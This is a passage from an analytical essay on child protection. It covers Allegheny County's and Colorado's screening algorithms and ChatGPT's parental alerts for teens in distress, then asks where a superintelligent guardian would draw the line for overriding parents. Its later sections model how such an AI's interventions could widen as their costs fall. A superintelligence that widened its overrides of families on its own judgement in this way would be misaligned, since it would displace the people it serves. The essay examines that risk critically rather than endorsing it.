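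A call screener lists everyone in the household and looks them up in a county database that links child-protection records with those of the courts, the jail and other services. Screeners could read these records before 2016, but the county gave little guidance on how to use them and could not tell whether screeners had looked.

The tool uses the linked records to estimate, for each child in the home, the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years. Race is not one of the inputs. The tool converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. What happens next depends on that score and on the children's ages. A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives these rules:

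- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" notice instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a "low-risk" notice, and the default is not to investigate.
- Otherwise the screener sees the number and there is no default.

Staff can depart from either default. They need a supervisor's approval to leave a high-risk family alone, and an early study found that supervisors gave it in about a quarter of cases. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score.

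The tool predicts whether officials and a judge will remove a child, which is not quite the same as predicting harm. Officials don't remove a child whose abuse goes unnoticed, and a family that agencies already watch closely is more likely to have its failings recorded. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again, but the county dropped that prediction because a further report might have little to do with serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a better indicator, since a court has to approve it. But Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which claims more than the research describes.

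Past reports count towards the score, even though a report is only an allegation. This is compatible with the English rule in Re J, which bars unproved allegations as grounds for a care order but not for an investigation. But it means that information a court might have to ignore helps determine which families come before a court.

The predictions are useful but far from certain. Researchers test such tools by pairing a child who was later removed from home with one who was not, and counting how often the removed child had the higher score. Chance would give 50%. Allegheny's tool reached 72% in 2019, and a similar tool in Colorado reached 76%. On the Colorado scale, which runs up to 20, a score of 1 meant a removal risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Risk therefore does not rise in proportion to the score, and slightly more than half of the children with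 the highest score would probably stay at home.

### Who gets looked at

After the county adopted the tool, it began to investigate different families, though Pennsylvania's law on when a child can be removed stayed the same. According to the county's research summary, screeners had previously investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These categories come from the tool's own scores, so the comparison assumes the scores are meaningful. With the tool, screeners investigated fewer low-scoring families and more high-scoring ones.

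The overall chance of an investigation changed much less. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the county had any tool with about 20,000 reported after it introduced an updated version. The chance rose by about two percentage points, almost entirely because of the high-risk notices. They warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from other policy changes, or say what would have happened without COVID-19.

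Race has been the most disputed part of the evidence. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score without any human judgement. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in their *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the numbers again. These are the shares of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated:

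| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers who could see the score and depart from it therefore produced a gap less than half as wide as the score alone would have. The original data had shown the same pattern, with a gap of 9 points for the workers and 20 for the score alone. The accuracy result changed with the correction. In the original data, decisions by the score alone matched later events more often than the workers' decisions did, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but in the corrected data the workers were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could safely be called more accurate.

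The hypothetical county was also much more active than the real one. The figures for the score alone match the share of children the tool rated high risk, which was 58% of those reported, whereas only 26% qualified for a default investigation. A racial gap remains at this stricter level, where about 33% of Black children qualified, compared with 21% of white children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody designed the tool to work without people. They compared screening before and after its introduction and found that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or almost half. Stapleton and colleagues may have found a smaller change because they counted children over three and a half years, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over nearly ten.

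The two studies can both be right, because they compare the county's practice with different alternatives. People using the score seem to have treated Black and white families more alike than they would have by following the score alone, and somewhat more alike than they did without it. The improvement was mostly among high-scoring reports. Screeners have less room to treat similar families differently when an investigation is the default, and part of the gap probably closed because the county began to investigate high-risk white families it would once have dismissed. That would fit the Michigan finding that officials too often leave white children in danger.

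### How much workers rely on the score

Screeners did not always follow the score. During the first year, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined this period and found that screeners' decisions followed the scores families should have received more closely than the scores on the screen. Screeners had the rest of the file and noticed, at least some of the time, that the score did not fit it. The study also found no sign that their overrides added to racial disparities.

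Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually kept the decision and explained the difference by saying that the software relied too much on a family's history and had no information about the context. They did not resist the software on principle.

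This is reassuring if the worry is that people will defer to a machine, but it makes it less clear what the score is for. The county's summary describes other interviews with Allegheny's screeners, which found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some re-ran it with slightly different details to work this out, and some felt under pressure to follow it. When screeners override a score they do not understand, they may be using good judgement or guessing.

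In the most careful test, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised which families' scores staff could see in a large Colorado county. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to read the new reports, and they investigated about 30% of them. The software could not read the new allegation. Its score mostly summarised the family's past contact with child protection, which the workers could have looked up themselves.

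When teams could see a family's score, its children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, just missing the usual 5% standard. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and that result just met the standard. Children with very severe index values were 60% rarer, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test in advance.

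The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring families more often. Their notes suggest that the score spared them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more time to discuss what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the software would have done on its own, because the county could not legally or practically let it make the decisions. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better.

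The evidence on race from this trial is thin, since it included only 170 Black children. When the team could not see the score, low-scoring Black children were much more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, but the two groups were about equally likely to be investigated when it could. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant fall in disparities in children's health, but that result came from a software error, and the corrected estimate could be due to chance.

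### When a score leads to removal

In Allegheny and Colorado, the score is used before an investigation but not by the investigators. Northampton County tried it at a later stage. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a score alongside the usual records for some of the children. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at the highest predicted risk, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the score did not appear to widen racial disparities.

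Both groups of children lived under the same law, so the extra placements came from what the supervisors knew or noticed. This is the clearest evidence that software can increase removals without any change in the legal threshold. The extra placements may well have been an improvement, since the fall in later reports suggests that the supervisors were finding children who needed help. Part of that fall, though, may only reflect that children in foster care have fewer chances to be maltreated at home.

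The cut-offs in such a tool are thresholds too, but no legislature sets them. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier version of Allegheny's low-risk rule, which covered families with a score below 11 and no child under 12. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as seven, so the county would leave more families alone by default. This favoured parents, but the county made the change administratively and could lower the high-risk cut-off from 18 to 15 in the same way. More families would then face investigation without any change in the law for a parent to challenge.

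The county's summary describes discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, who were mostly hostile to the score. They feared that it widened surveillance and repeated old biases, and some thought the county should give the money to families instead. The county regards these concerns as mostly unjustified. Its evidence answers the concern about racial bias fairly well, at least when the score is compared with what screeners did before. It answers the concern about surveillance less well, because a parent who learns that contact with other county services may feed into the score has a reason to avoid those services, however accurate the score is.

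The county still describes the tool as in use, and interest elsewhere is growing. Oregon dropped its own tool in 2022, but the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in 2026 on the opportunities for predictive models in child welfare, according to the think tank FREOPP. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a hostile investigation published on Substack, reports that the agency is also offering $6 million for pilot projects, and that a federal inquiry into whether Allegheny's tool discriminates against disabled people has been open since 2022 without public findings.

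### Chatbots that tell parents

Allegheny County's software gives officials information about parents. Since September 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had a system that gives parents information about their children.

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT after Adam Raine, a teenager in Southern California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 and his parents sued the company. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reports that they blamed OpenAI's "deliberate design choices" and said the chatbot had given him advice on how to end his life. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* adds that Congress and federal agencies were also pressing the company to act.

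ChatGPT's users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission if they are under 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Parents can now link their account to their child's and control some of what ChatGPT does. If the software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI admits that it will sometimes raise false alarms, but says that this is better than staying silent.

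When OpenAI introduced the alerts, it was still working out when and how it would notify the authorities. HealthDay's *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls* (2025) reported that the version of ChatGPT for under-18s could involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it "may be reasonable" to notify the authorities when a minor talks about suicide and the parents cannot be reached.

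This is closer to a harm threshold than to a best interests test. Many parents would like to know that their daughter has been asking a chatbot about drugs or a boyfriend, and some might use the knowledge well, but the company alerts them only to signs of serious danger. Its tolerance for false alarms also resembles the care cases, in which a grave enough harm need not be probable to justify intervention. An unnecessary message to a loving parent does far less harm than an unnecessary visit from a social worker.

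The Associated Press's *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots to better respond to teens in distress* (2025) reports that Meta announced changes to how its chatbots respond to teenagers in distress in the same week as OpenAI. California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. As enacted, it requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring the user to a crisis service such as a helpline. For users whom the company knows to be minors, it also requires regular reminders that they are talking to an AI. It does not require the company to tell a parent, so the child decides whether to seek help, whereas OpenAI's rule brings in an adult whether or not the child agrees.

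### When the parent is the danger

Alerting a parent is usually right, for the same reasons that parents get to make decisions for their children, and because a parent may be close enough to help immediately. But suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her father beats her, and the linked parent account is his. He would learn from an alert that she has been talking about how she feels. Even if the alert quoted nothing from the conversation, he would probably ask her what she said.

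Contacting the authorities only when parents can't be reached does not solve this, because a violent father may be easy to reach. In the United States, the law requires teachers and doctors who suspect that a parent is abusing a child to report it to the authorities, and a sensible teacher would not call the father first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's reviewers see 1,000 conversations that look like emergencies, of which 100 are real. A parent is dangerous in 45 of the 900 false alarms and in 20 of the 100 real emergencies, where the rate is higher because abuse can itself cause despair. If the company alerts every parent, it brings a helpful parent to 80 children in real danger but also alerts a dangerous parent in 65 homes. If the reviewers also look for signs that the child is afraid of the parent, spot half of the dangerous homes, and contact somebody else in those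 cases, all 80 children still get help from a parent, but only about 33 dangerous parents receive an alert.

So the better rule is to ask both whether a child is in danger and who should be told. If the child's own words suggest that a parent is hurting her, the alert should go to child protection or, if her life is at risk that night, to the emergency services. In Allegheny, the county must investigate a report that a father is beating his daughter, so the score would play no part in the response. Some children will accuse a parent unfairly, and the family may then face an investigation. But investigators are trained to find out whether an accusation is true, unlike a parent who receives an alert about himself.

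Cases involving a child's secrets are harder. A boy in a strict religious family might be in despair because he is gay and expects his parents to throw him out. They have not hurt him, and they may love him more than he thinks. English law gives such a child some privacy from his parents. In *Gillick*, the case on children's consent to treatment, a mother sought an assurance that doctors would not give her daughters contraceptive advice without telling her, and she lost. Doctors can still break a child's confidence when there is a risk of serious harm.

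That seems a reasonable model for a chatbot company. If the boy may die that night, somebody has to know, and a parent may be the only person close enough to help. But the alert can leave out the reason and say only that he should not be alone. If he is merely unhappy, the company has no good reason to tell his parents anything, even if they would like to know. The reviewers may not be able to tell a boy who fears a row from one who fears a beating, because they have only the conversation, whereas a social worker can visit the home and talk to his teachers.

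Reviewers would also have to allow for children changing their behaviour once they know the rule. J, the 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness in England, told a judge that he would choose a riskier plan if doctors might give him blood against his will. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may contact her father can say less to it, or move to a chatbot that contacts nobody. The children with most to fear from their parents have the strongest reason to do this, and nobody would then receive an alert about them.

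## What the cases share, and where a superintelligence would step in

The disputes over care, medicine, schooling and religion differ in what had to go wrong before an outsider could act, who could ask for intervention, what counted as harm, and how much the child's own view mattered.

| Case | What triggers intervention | Who can ask | What counts as harm | What the child's view does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
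| Amelia, England (care) | Significant harm, suffered or likely | Local authority | Ill-treatment, or damage to health or development, including emotional | Nothing at the threshold, one factor at the welfare stage |
| Charlie Gard, England (treatment) | Parents and doctors cannot agree | Hospital | No minimum, because the judge decides what is best | Nothing for a baby; a judge weighs a competent teenager's refusal but can override it |
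| Colin Newmark, Delaware (treatment) | Neglect, which depends on the treatment's odds and burdens | State agency | Death or serious illness | The court noted his fear |
| Amish teenagers, Wisconsin (school) | Breach of the attendance law | State | Danger to health or safety, or a burden on society | Little, though one justice wanted to hear them |
| The Wunderlichs, Germany (school) | Danger to the child | Education and youth authorities | Isolation and absence from school | Did not change the result |
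| Twelve Tribes, Germany (religion) | Caning | Youth office | Inhuman or degrading punishment | Two sisters asked to go home and the court refused |
| Hasidic family, England (religion) | Parents disagree | Either parent | None needed | One factor among several |

Almost none of these rules let an outsider intervene merely because it has a better idea. Even when English judges apply the best interests test without a harm threshold, they do so only after a disagreement between parents and doctors, or between the parents, has brought the case to them. Judges don't look for families whose decisions they could improve, and a superintelligent guardian would need an explicit rule to hold back in the same way.

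None of the seven cases began with a request from the child, either. English law lets a child who understands enough ask a court's permission to apply for some family orders, but she has to know about this and find a lawyer.

### Reasons to tolerate less than the best

One reason to leave parents alone is that judges are bad at predicting how children will turn out. The experts in Re B disagreed about whether support at home would keep Amelia safe, and nobody will ever find out who was right. A threshold that lets judges act only on serious harm gives them fewer chances to make such mistakes, which limits the damage.

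How far this reason weakens depends on how accurate the guardian is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every 10,000 children will suffer serious harm at home, and that a judge correctly classifies 95% of those children and 95% of the rest. He will find 95 of the 100, but he will also flag 495 children who would have been fine, so he will be wrong about five in six of the families he acts against. A guardian that was right 99.9% of the time would miss almost nobody and wrongly flag about ten children, or one in eleven of those it flagged. When a child's life is at stake, it would be hard to justify relying on the judge instead. Some uncertainty would remain, particularly about milder harms, because a child's life also depends on friendships and accidents that have not happened yet.

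The poor quality of state care also becomes a weaker reason not to intervene. Doyle found that foster care harmed children at the margin of removal in Illinois, and a superintelligence could presumably arrange something better. But it would also have more ways to help without overruling anyone. For example, it could offer an exhausted mother a night nurse, and most parents would say yes. Overruling parents would therefore seldom meet Diekema's condition that nothing less intrusive would prevent the harm. Removal would also still separate a child from people she loves, however good the new home was.

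People also disagree about what makes a good life, and greater intelligence would settle only some of these disagreements. Whether implants help deaf children of deaf parents to speak is a factual question, and knowing the answer would considerably weaken one side's case. The question of whether a contented Amish farmer would have done better as an engineer may have no answer. If it does, a superintelligence might find it, although the parents would have no way to check. If there are several good answers, greater intelligence doesn't help anyone choose between them.

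Children make this problem worse because their upbringing helps to form the adult who will later judge it. Suppose the guardian correctly predicts that if a girl grows up Amish and leaves school at 14, she will be glad of it at 40, and that if she goes to high school and university instead, she will be glad of that. These predictions give the guardian no reason to overrule her parents. It would have a reason if she would clearly regret one of the two childhoods, which suggests that foresight is more useful for ruling out bad upbringings than for picking the best one.

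The intimacy of family life gives parents a claim that does not depend on their having good judgement. *Family Values* (Brighouse and Swift, 2014) argues that children need a close, loving relationship with an adult who has authority over them, and that the adult gains something from it that friends and lovers cannot provide. Noggle compares a parent to a trustee. Brighouse and Swift agree that parents must act for the child, but add that doing so is part of a good life for the parent. A family would therefore lose something by having a machine read the bedtime stories, even if it read them better than the father.

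In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, Swift uses the same argument to explain why he might raise his own child in his religion when nobody thinks he may raise someone else's child in it. The argument also limits parents' authority to what the relationship needs, though it is not clear exactly how much that is. In *Family Values Reconsidered*, a reply to critics, Brighouse and Swift acknowledge that their views on parents' rights to shape children's values are somewhat unclear.

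Close supervision could damage this relationship even if the supervisor never made a mistake. A mother who expects a correction whenever she does something second-best will start to ask what the guardian would approve, and her son will learn that she is not really in charge. But parents today know that the state can take away a child they beat, and for most of them this does not disturb daily life. The damage depends on how often the guardian steps in and how trivial the occasion is, so intimacy is a reason to set a high threshold, but not to do without a guardian. Secret supervision would avoid the anxiety only by deceiving the family about who makes the decisions.

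If a better outcome were always enough to justify intervening, the guardian would eventually have to consider who should raise each child. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to go that far in the 1988 surrogacy case Baby M. In a passage quoted in Godwin's 2015 law review article *Against Parental Rights*, the court said that a parent does not lose her rights merely because a child would be "better off with one set of parents than with another". Without that rule few families would be secure, because almost any ranking of homes would include a better one for nearly every child.

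Brighouse and Swift do not think that biology is enough to rule out allotting children by merit. The Philosophers' Magazine's *What Justifies the Family* reports their view that, other things being equal, a child has no claim on her biological parents to raise her, though the reviewer finds this part of the book underdeveloped. Brighouse and Swift still do not conclude that the most skilled adults should get the children, because they also count adults' interest in being parents. They therefore accept arrangements that are somewhat worse for children than the best possible ones.

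There is also a political reason not to allot children by merit. Whoever chooses the parents has a large say in what the next generation believes. For much of the twentieth century Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families, and many officials sincerely thought this was for the children's good. So assuming a benevolent guardian removes less of the danger than it seems to. A single guardian could also make the same mistake in every home at once, whereas separate families make different mistakes. And parents who could lose a child by falling in a merit ranking would have good reason not to criticise it.

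### The case against parental rights

Samantha Godwin thinks arguments like these are too lenient toward parents. She claims that parental rights in American law work much like property rights, even though few parents think of their children as property. A parent can exclude other people from a child's life, choose who adopts the child, and name a guardian in a will. A parent can also use force on the child that would be battery if used on an adult. In many states, the police can detain a child who leaves home without permission.

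She also argues that the child's best interests seldom limit these rights. Judges use them mainly to settle disputes between two parents. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled for a mother against a Washington law that let a court grant other people visits with a child over a parent's objection if it thought the visits best for the child. In *Reno v. Flores* (1993), it said that once a child's care meets certain minimum standards, the child's interests may come second to the parents' own.

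Godwin reasons that if parents had authority for the child's sake, proof that a decision was bad for the child would be enough to overturn it. The best reply is that judges are often wrong about what is bad for a child, so a rule that makes them ignore parents' small errors may do children more good overall. This reply works well for a family court, but it would be much weaker for a guardian that was rarely wrong. Parents' authority would then have to rest mainly on intimacy, on real disagreement about values, and on the danger of letting one institution choose everybody's upbringing.

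Godwin's most original argument concerns desire-contingent goods, her term for things that are good for a person only if that person wants them. Someone who loves the saxophone, for example, may gain enormously from learning it, but someone who doesn't want to play is no worse off for never learning. If a father forces lessons on an unwilling daughter, she is coerced and gets no benefit, so the lessons are really for him. Godwin puts religious attendance, hobbies, manners and the choice between two adequate schools in the same category. Food, safety and a basic education are different, because a child needs them whether or not she wants them.

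One objection is that children often come to love what their parents once made them do. Godwin answers that nobody can know this in advance, that many adults resent what their parents forced on them, and that the child might have spent the hour of saxophone on something she would have loved more. A guardian that predicted well would weaken that answer, since it might know which girl would be grateful at 30. But this would support the guardian's choices, and hardly the parents'. Godwin's reasoning also counts against the guardian when the child would never come to want the thing, because a saxophone lesson is no better for her if a superintelligence imposes it than if her father does.

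In reply to Brighouse and Swift, she says their argument may show that the state should not break up a loving family, but it does not follow that the state should help a parent impose the relationship on the child. Similarly, the state must not forbid two people to be friends, but neither has a legal duty to stay friends. She adds that opponents of reform once predicted marriage would collapse if husbands lost their legal power over their wives, but marriage survived.

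Godwin is right that a claim against the state is different from a claim against the child. The comparison with friendship is weaker, especially for young children. Friends can leave each other, but a five-year-old has nowhere to go, and somebody has to insist that she go to bed and brush her teeth. Godwin accepts parental powers that meet a child's needs, so the dispute is over the large middle ground of church, music, friends and manners. There Godwin's argument gets stronger as the child gets older. If a 15-year-old prefers one of two schools that the law regards as acceptable, she will attend an acceptable school even if her choice turns out to be the worse one.

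These reforms would require different amounts of state power. If police stopped detaining runaways merely for disobeying their parents, the state would be doing less. Preventing a mother from making her ten-year-old go to church would require monitoring at home, as would Clayton's limit on parents. Godwin would limit parents in roughly the way the law limits teachers, who can keep a child from hurting herself but may not impose their personal values. That limit is easier to enforce on teachers, because they work in a building full of witnesses.

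### Four places for the line

The guardian could draw its line in at least four places. Under an injury line, it would override parents only to prevent death, serious injury or severe neglect. Under an open-future line, it would also act when an upbringing was going to leave a child unable to choose another life as an adult. Under a best-interests line, it would act whenever it knew of something better. Under a request line, it would act when the child asked for help and otherwise stay out. The same families come out very differently:

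| Family | Injury only | Injury plus open future | Best interests | When the child asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby whose parents refuse a life-saving transfusion | Steps in | Steps in | Steps in | Stays out, because a baby cannot ask |
| Twelve Tribes children | Depends on whether caning counts as serious injury | Steps in if the community also closes off other lives | Steps in if that hurts them less than the caning | Leaves the two sisters at home, as they wished |
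| Lee Larson's deaf sons | Stays out | May order implants, since early surgery works best | Orders implants if they would help without her cooperation | Waits until the boys can decide |
| Amish teenagers | Stays out | Requires school unless they could catch up later | Depends on each child | Helps any who want high school |
| Hasidic parents who agree on a narrow schooling | Stays out | Probably requires a broader one | Probably chooses another school | Helps a child who wants something else |
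| J, aged 17, who refuses blood | Stays out, because the risk is remote | Stays out | Could go either way | Supports his refusal |
| Child at a mediocre school when a better one has room | Stays out | Stays out | Moves her | Helps if she wants to move |

The injury line is the easiest to understand and leaves parents the most freedom, but it handles borderline cases badly. The caned children had no lasting marks, so a guardian that looked only at physical severity might have done nothing while adults hit toddlers with rods. A guardian could avoid this with a short public list of things nobody may do to a child, much as the European Court of Human Rights did. Slow emotional harm, such as Judge Cryan feared in Re B, doesn't fit a list or a severity scale very well. A guardian might predict that harm far better than he could, which is a reason to let the guardian count severe emotional harm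 when the evidence is strong.

Whether the open-future line justifies intervention depends on what the guardian can do later, in medicine as well as schooling. If the guardian developed an implant that worked as well at 20 as at three, it would have no reason under this line to overrule Larson and operate on her three-year-old. Before overruling a parent to keep an option open, the guardian should therefore ask whether it could reopen the option when the child grows up. A few losses, such as a childhood friendship or a native accent, might be irreversible with any technology, but most upbringings close off some of those anyway.

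Under the best-interests line, the guardian would interfere constantly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a parent makes 20 small decisions a day about food, screens, bedtime and homework, and gets 95% of them right. The guardian would correct that parent once a day, even though almost anyone would call the parent excellent. The guardian could count the annoyance as a harm to the child and let most of the errors pass. But it would then be setting a threshold case by case, and the family wouldn't know where it was.

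The request line treats the child as a person with her own view, which the other three can easily fail to do. But on its own it leaves babies unprotected and does little for older children who are frightened or have never seen another way to live. Martin Seiferth, who had absorbed his father's fear of surgery, would not have asked for an operation. Parents could also punish a child for asking, so the guardian would need to let her ask privately.

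American abortion law has offered a limited version of this. Godwin describes the rule that states requiring a parent's consent also had to let a girl go to a judge instead. The judge would approve if she was mature enough to decide or if an abortion was in her interests. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but some states still have the procedure. It is a useful model because the girl can start a case by herself. In a similar system run by a guardian, a child's request would open a case without deciding it, much as one parent's objection did for the Hasidic family. The guardian would talk sympathetically with a six-year-old who asked for a new mother because hers had taken away a tablet. It might find a school place for a 14-year-old who wanted to go to high school, and help her talk to her parents.

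The most defensible arrangement combines an injury line that includes severe emotional harm, a short list of banned acts, and a right for any child to ask for help. The guardian could protect children's open futures mostly by offering things like free education at any age, and override parents to protect those futures only if the loss would be grave and permanent. Some children would grow up with less than they could have had, but parents would keep nearly all decisions about how to raise their children.

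### Communities that people can leave

A guardian might instead avoid judging upbringings at all and let communities set their own rules. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed something like this for human governments in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). (Godwin borrows a different argument from the same book, against the idea that parents own what they helped to make. A man who pours his tomato juice into the sea does not come to own the sea.)

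Nozick thought that no single way of life would suit everyone, so the best society would be a "framework for utopia" in which people could found and join whatever communities they liked. A community could be as strict as its members wanted, but it could not force itself on outsiders, and its members could leave. A central authority might be necessary to protect communities from one another and to enforce the right to leave. Under this framework, the Amish could keep their rules, a commune could have no rules at all, and a guardian would mostly have to make sure that members could leave.

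Nozick admitted that children were a difficulty. They would somehow have to learn what other ways of life existed, but a community might consider it very important that its young people not hear about the sexually free community a hundred miles away. He didn't solve this problem, which is almost the dispute in Yoder. A guardian that makes sure every child knows about the alternatives changes the strictest communities, but the right to leave means little to children who don't know of anywhere else to go.

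Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave a more vivid version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagined people scattering across many islands and founding a society on each, with a central government to prevent wars, deal with harms that cross between islands, such as pollution, and protect people's freedom to leave. This is attractive for adults, because someone who hates an island's rules chose to live there and can move to another.

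A child born on the island did not choose to live there, and at eight she cannot leave alone, because somebody on the next island would have to bring her up. At 17 she could leave, but she might lose her parents and all her friends, as the children in *J v B* might have lost theirs merely by seeing their father. A central government can forbid an island to lock its harbour, but it cannot make people keep loving someone who has left. So freedom to leave mainly protects people who are nearly grown up. Younger children need protection where they are, and somebody has to decide how much.

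### Whose wishes count when the person is a child

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that nobody should set the line in advance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by an institute he co-founded, he gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. He wanted a superintelligence to do this for humanity as a whole and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we want to be, wherever those wishes agree.

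Yudkowsky did not want humans to treat each other in this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should drop the matter, because people predict each other badly and enjoy meddling. He noted that society recognises "dangerous exceptions", such as parents and children.

The method runs into trouble with a small child, who may have no wish to extrapolate. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult human. Yudkowsky says that plan comes from her genes and her parents. An AI that started only from the baby's own mind and made it smarter might produce a super-infant that never wanted to grow up in the ordinary sense. So he rejected starting from each individual's wishes separately and proposed starting from everyone's together. Humanity might then decide, for example, that a six-year-old must grow into an 18-year-old before choosing what to become.

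*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why very young children would be among the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. They will live in the future the AI shapes, ignoring powerless living people would be unfair, their relatives might object to leaving them out, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary to agree on. The article also warns that the whole scheme would be far too difficult for a first attempt at building a superintelligence.

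Including the child in this way gives her a voice in the general rules, along with billions of other people, but no special say over her own upbringing. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes favoured school until 16, they could override those of an Amish girl who would never have wanted that, however much she knew. Yudkowsky accepted that some people might affect others without their consent, and saw the alternative for infants as "following philosophy off a cliff". He suggested that, before the AI acted, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted result and say only yes or no. That could stop a catastrophe but would not help one girl with an unusual view.

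The requirement that wishes agree could produce something like a threshold. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would still want different pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the choice of toppings to them. Nearly everyone would presumably want it to save a starving baby, but they might never agree about Hasidic schools. Yudkowsky's first version also required less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular outcome, which would favour parents over anyone else with plans for their children.

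But these limits are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky moved the rule about prevention out of the starting design almost at once, and treated it as something humanity might adopt later. He did the same with his hope for a few background rules that would not "optimize every detail of individual lives", which he called a guess. Parents' discretion would also last only as long as people's extrapolated wishes differed. If better-informed people all came to oppose a religious upbringing, or an entirely secular one, the AI could act against it however little harm the upbringing did. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the normal practices that later generations might see as a crime, so neither the Wunderlichs nor the German authorities could count on the AI taking their side.

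He uses "spread" for an AI's uncertainty in predicting people's wishes, and says that where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave options open and wait. The girl who would be glad at 40 of either of two childhoods is in the same position. Under his rule, the guardian would keep both lives available to her until she was old enough to choose. The rule does not settle how much her parents may do in the meantime to make one more likely.

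## Whether a superintelligence's line would stay narrow

A superintelligent guardian could start with a high threshold for intervening and end up overriding far more parents than anyone intended, without becoming any less benevolent. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how.

### Three families

Suppose a score measures how well a child's life is going. Three children score 90, 75 and 30 under their parents' choices, and the best anyone could arrange for each is 95. The downside of intervening is measured on the same scale and covers the distress to the family, the risk of a mistake and the work of finding out what is going on.

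Under one rule, the guardian intervenes whenever the gain to the child exceeds the downside of intervening. For children in three families, the possible gains are 5, 20 and 65. If the downside is 50, the guardian intervenes only for the third child. If the downside falls to 10, the guardian also intervenes for the second, and if it falls to 1, for all three. The guardian intervenes more often because the downside has shrunk, although no child is worse off and the guardian's values haven't changed.

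Under another rule, the guardian intervenes only when a child falls below a fixed floor of 40. The third child is below that floor, so the guardian intervenes, whatever the downsides.

The floor could also depend on how other children are doing. Suppose it is half of what a similar child has. If a similar child has 80, the floor is 40, as before. If new technology doubles that level to 160 while nothing changes for these three families, the floor rises to 80 and the child at 75 falls below it.

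| Rule | Situation | Families overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Gain must exceed cost | Cost of 50 | 1 |
| Gain must exceed cost | Cost of 10 | 2 |
| Gain must exceed cost | Cost of 1 | 3 |
| Fixed floor of 40 | Any cost | 1 |
| Floor at half a similar child's level | Similar child has 80 | 1 |
| Floor at half a similar child's level | Similar child has 160 | 2 |

The best available life would presumably improve too. If it also reached 160, the first rule would cover all three families even at the old cost of 50. But people would disagree about how to score real lives, such as an Amish farmer's, so the model cannot settle where a floor should be.

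### Cheaper detection

The state stays out of families today in large part because it is hard to find out what happens inside them. This fits the record in England, where investigations, which cost councils relatively little, have grown much faster than removals.

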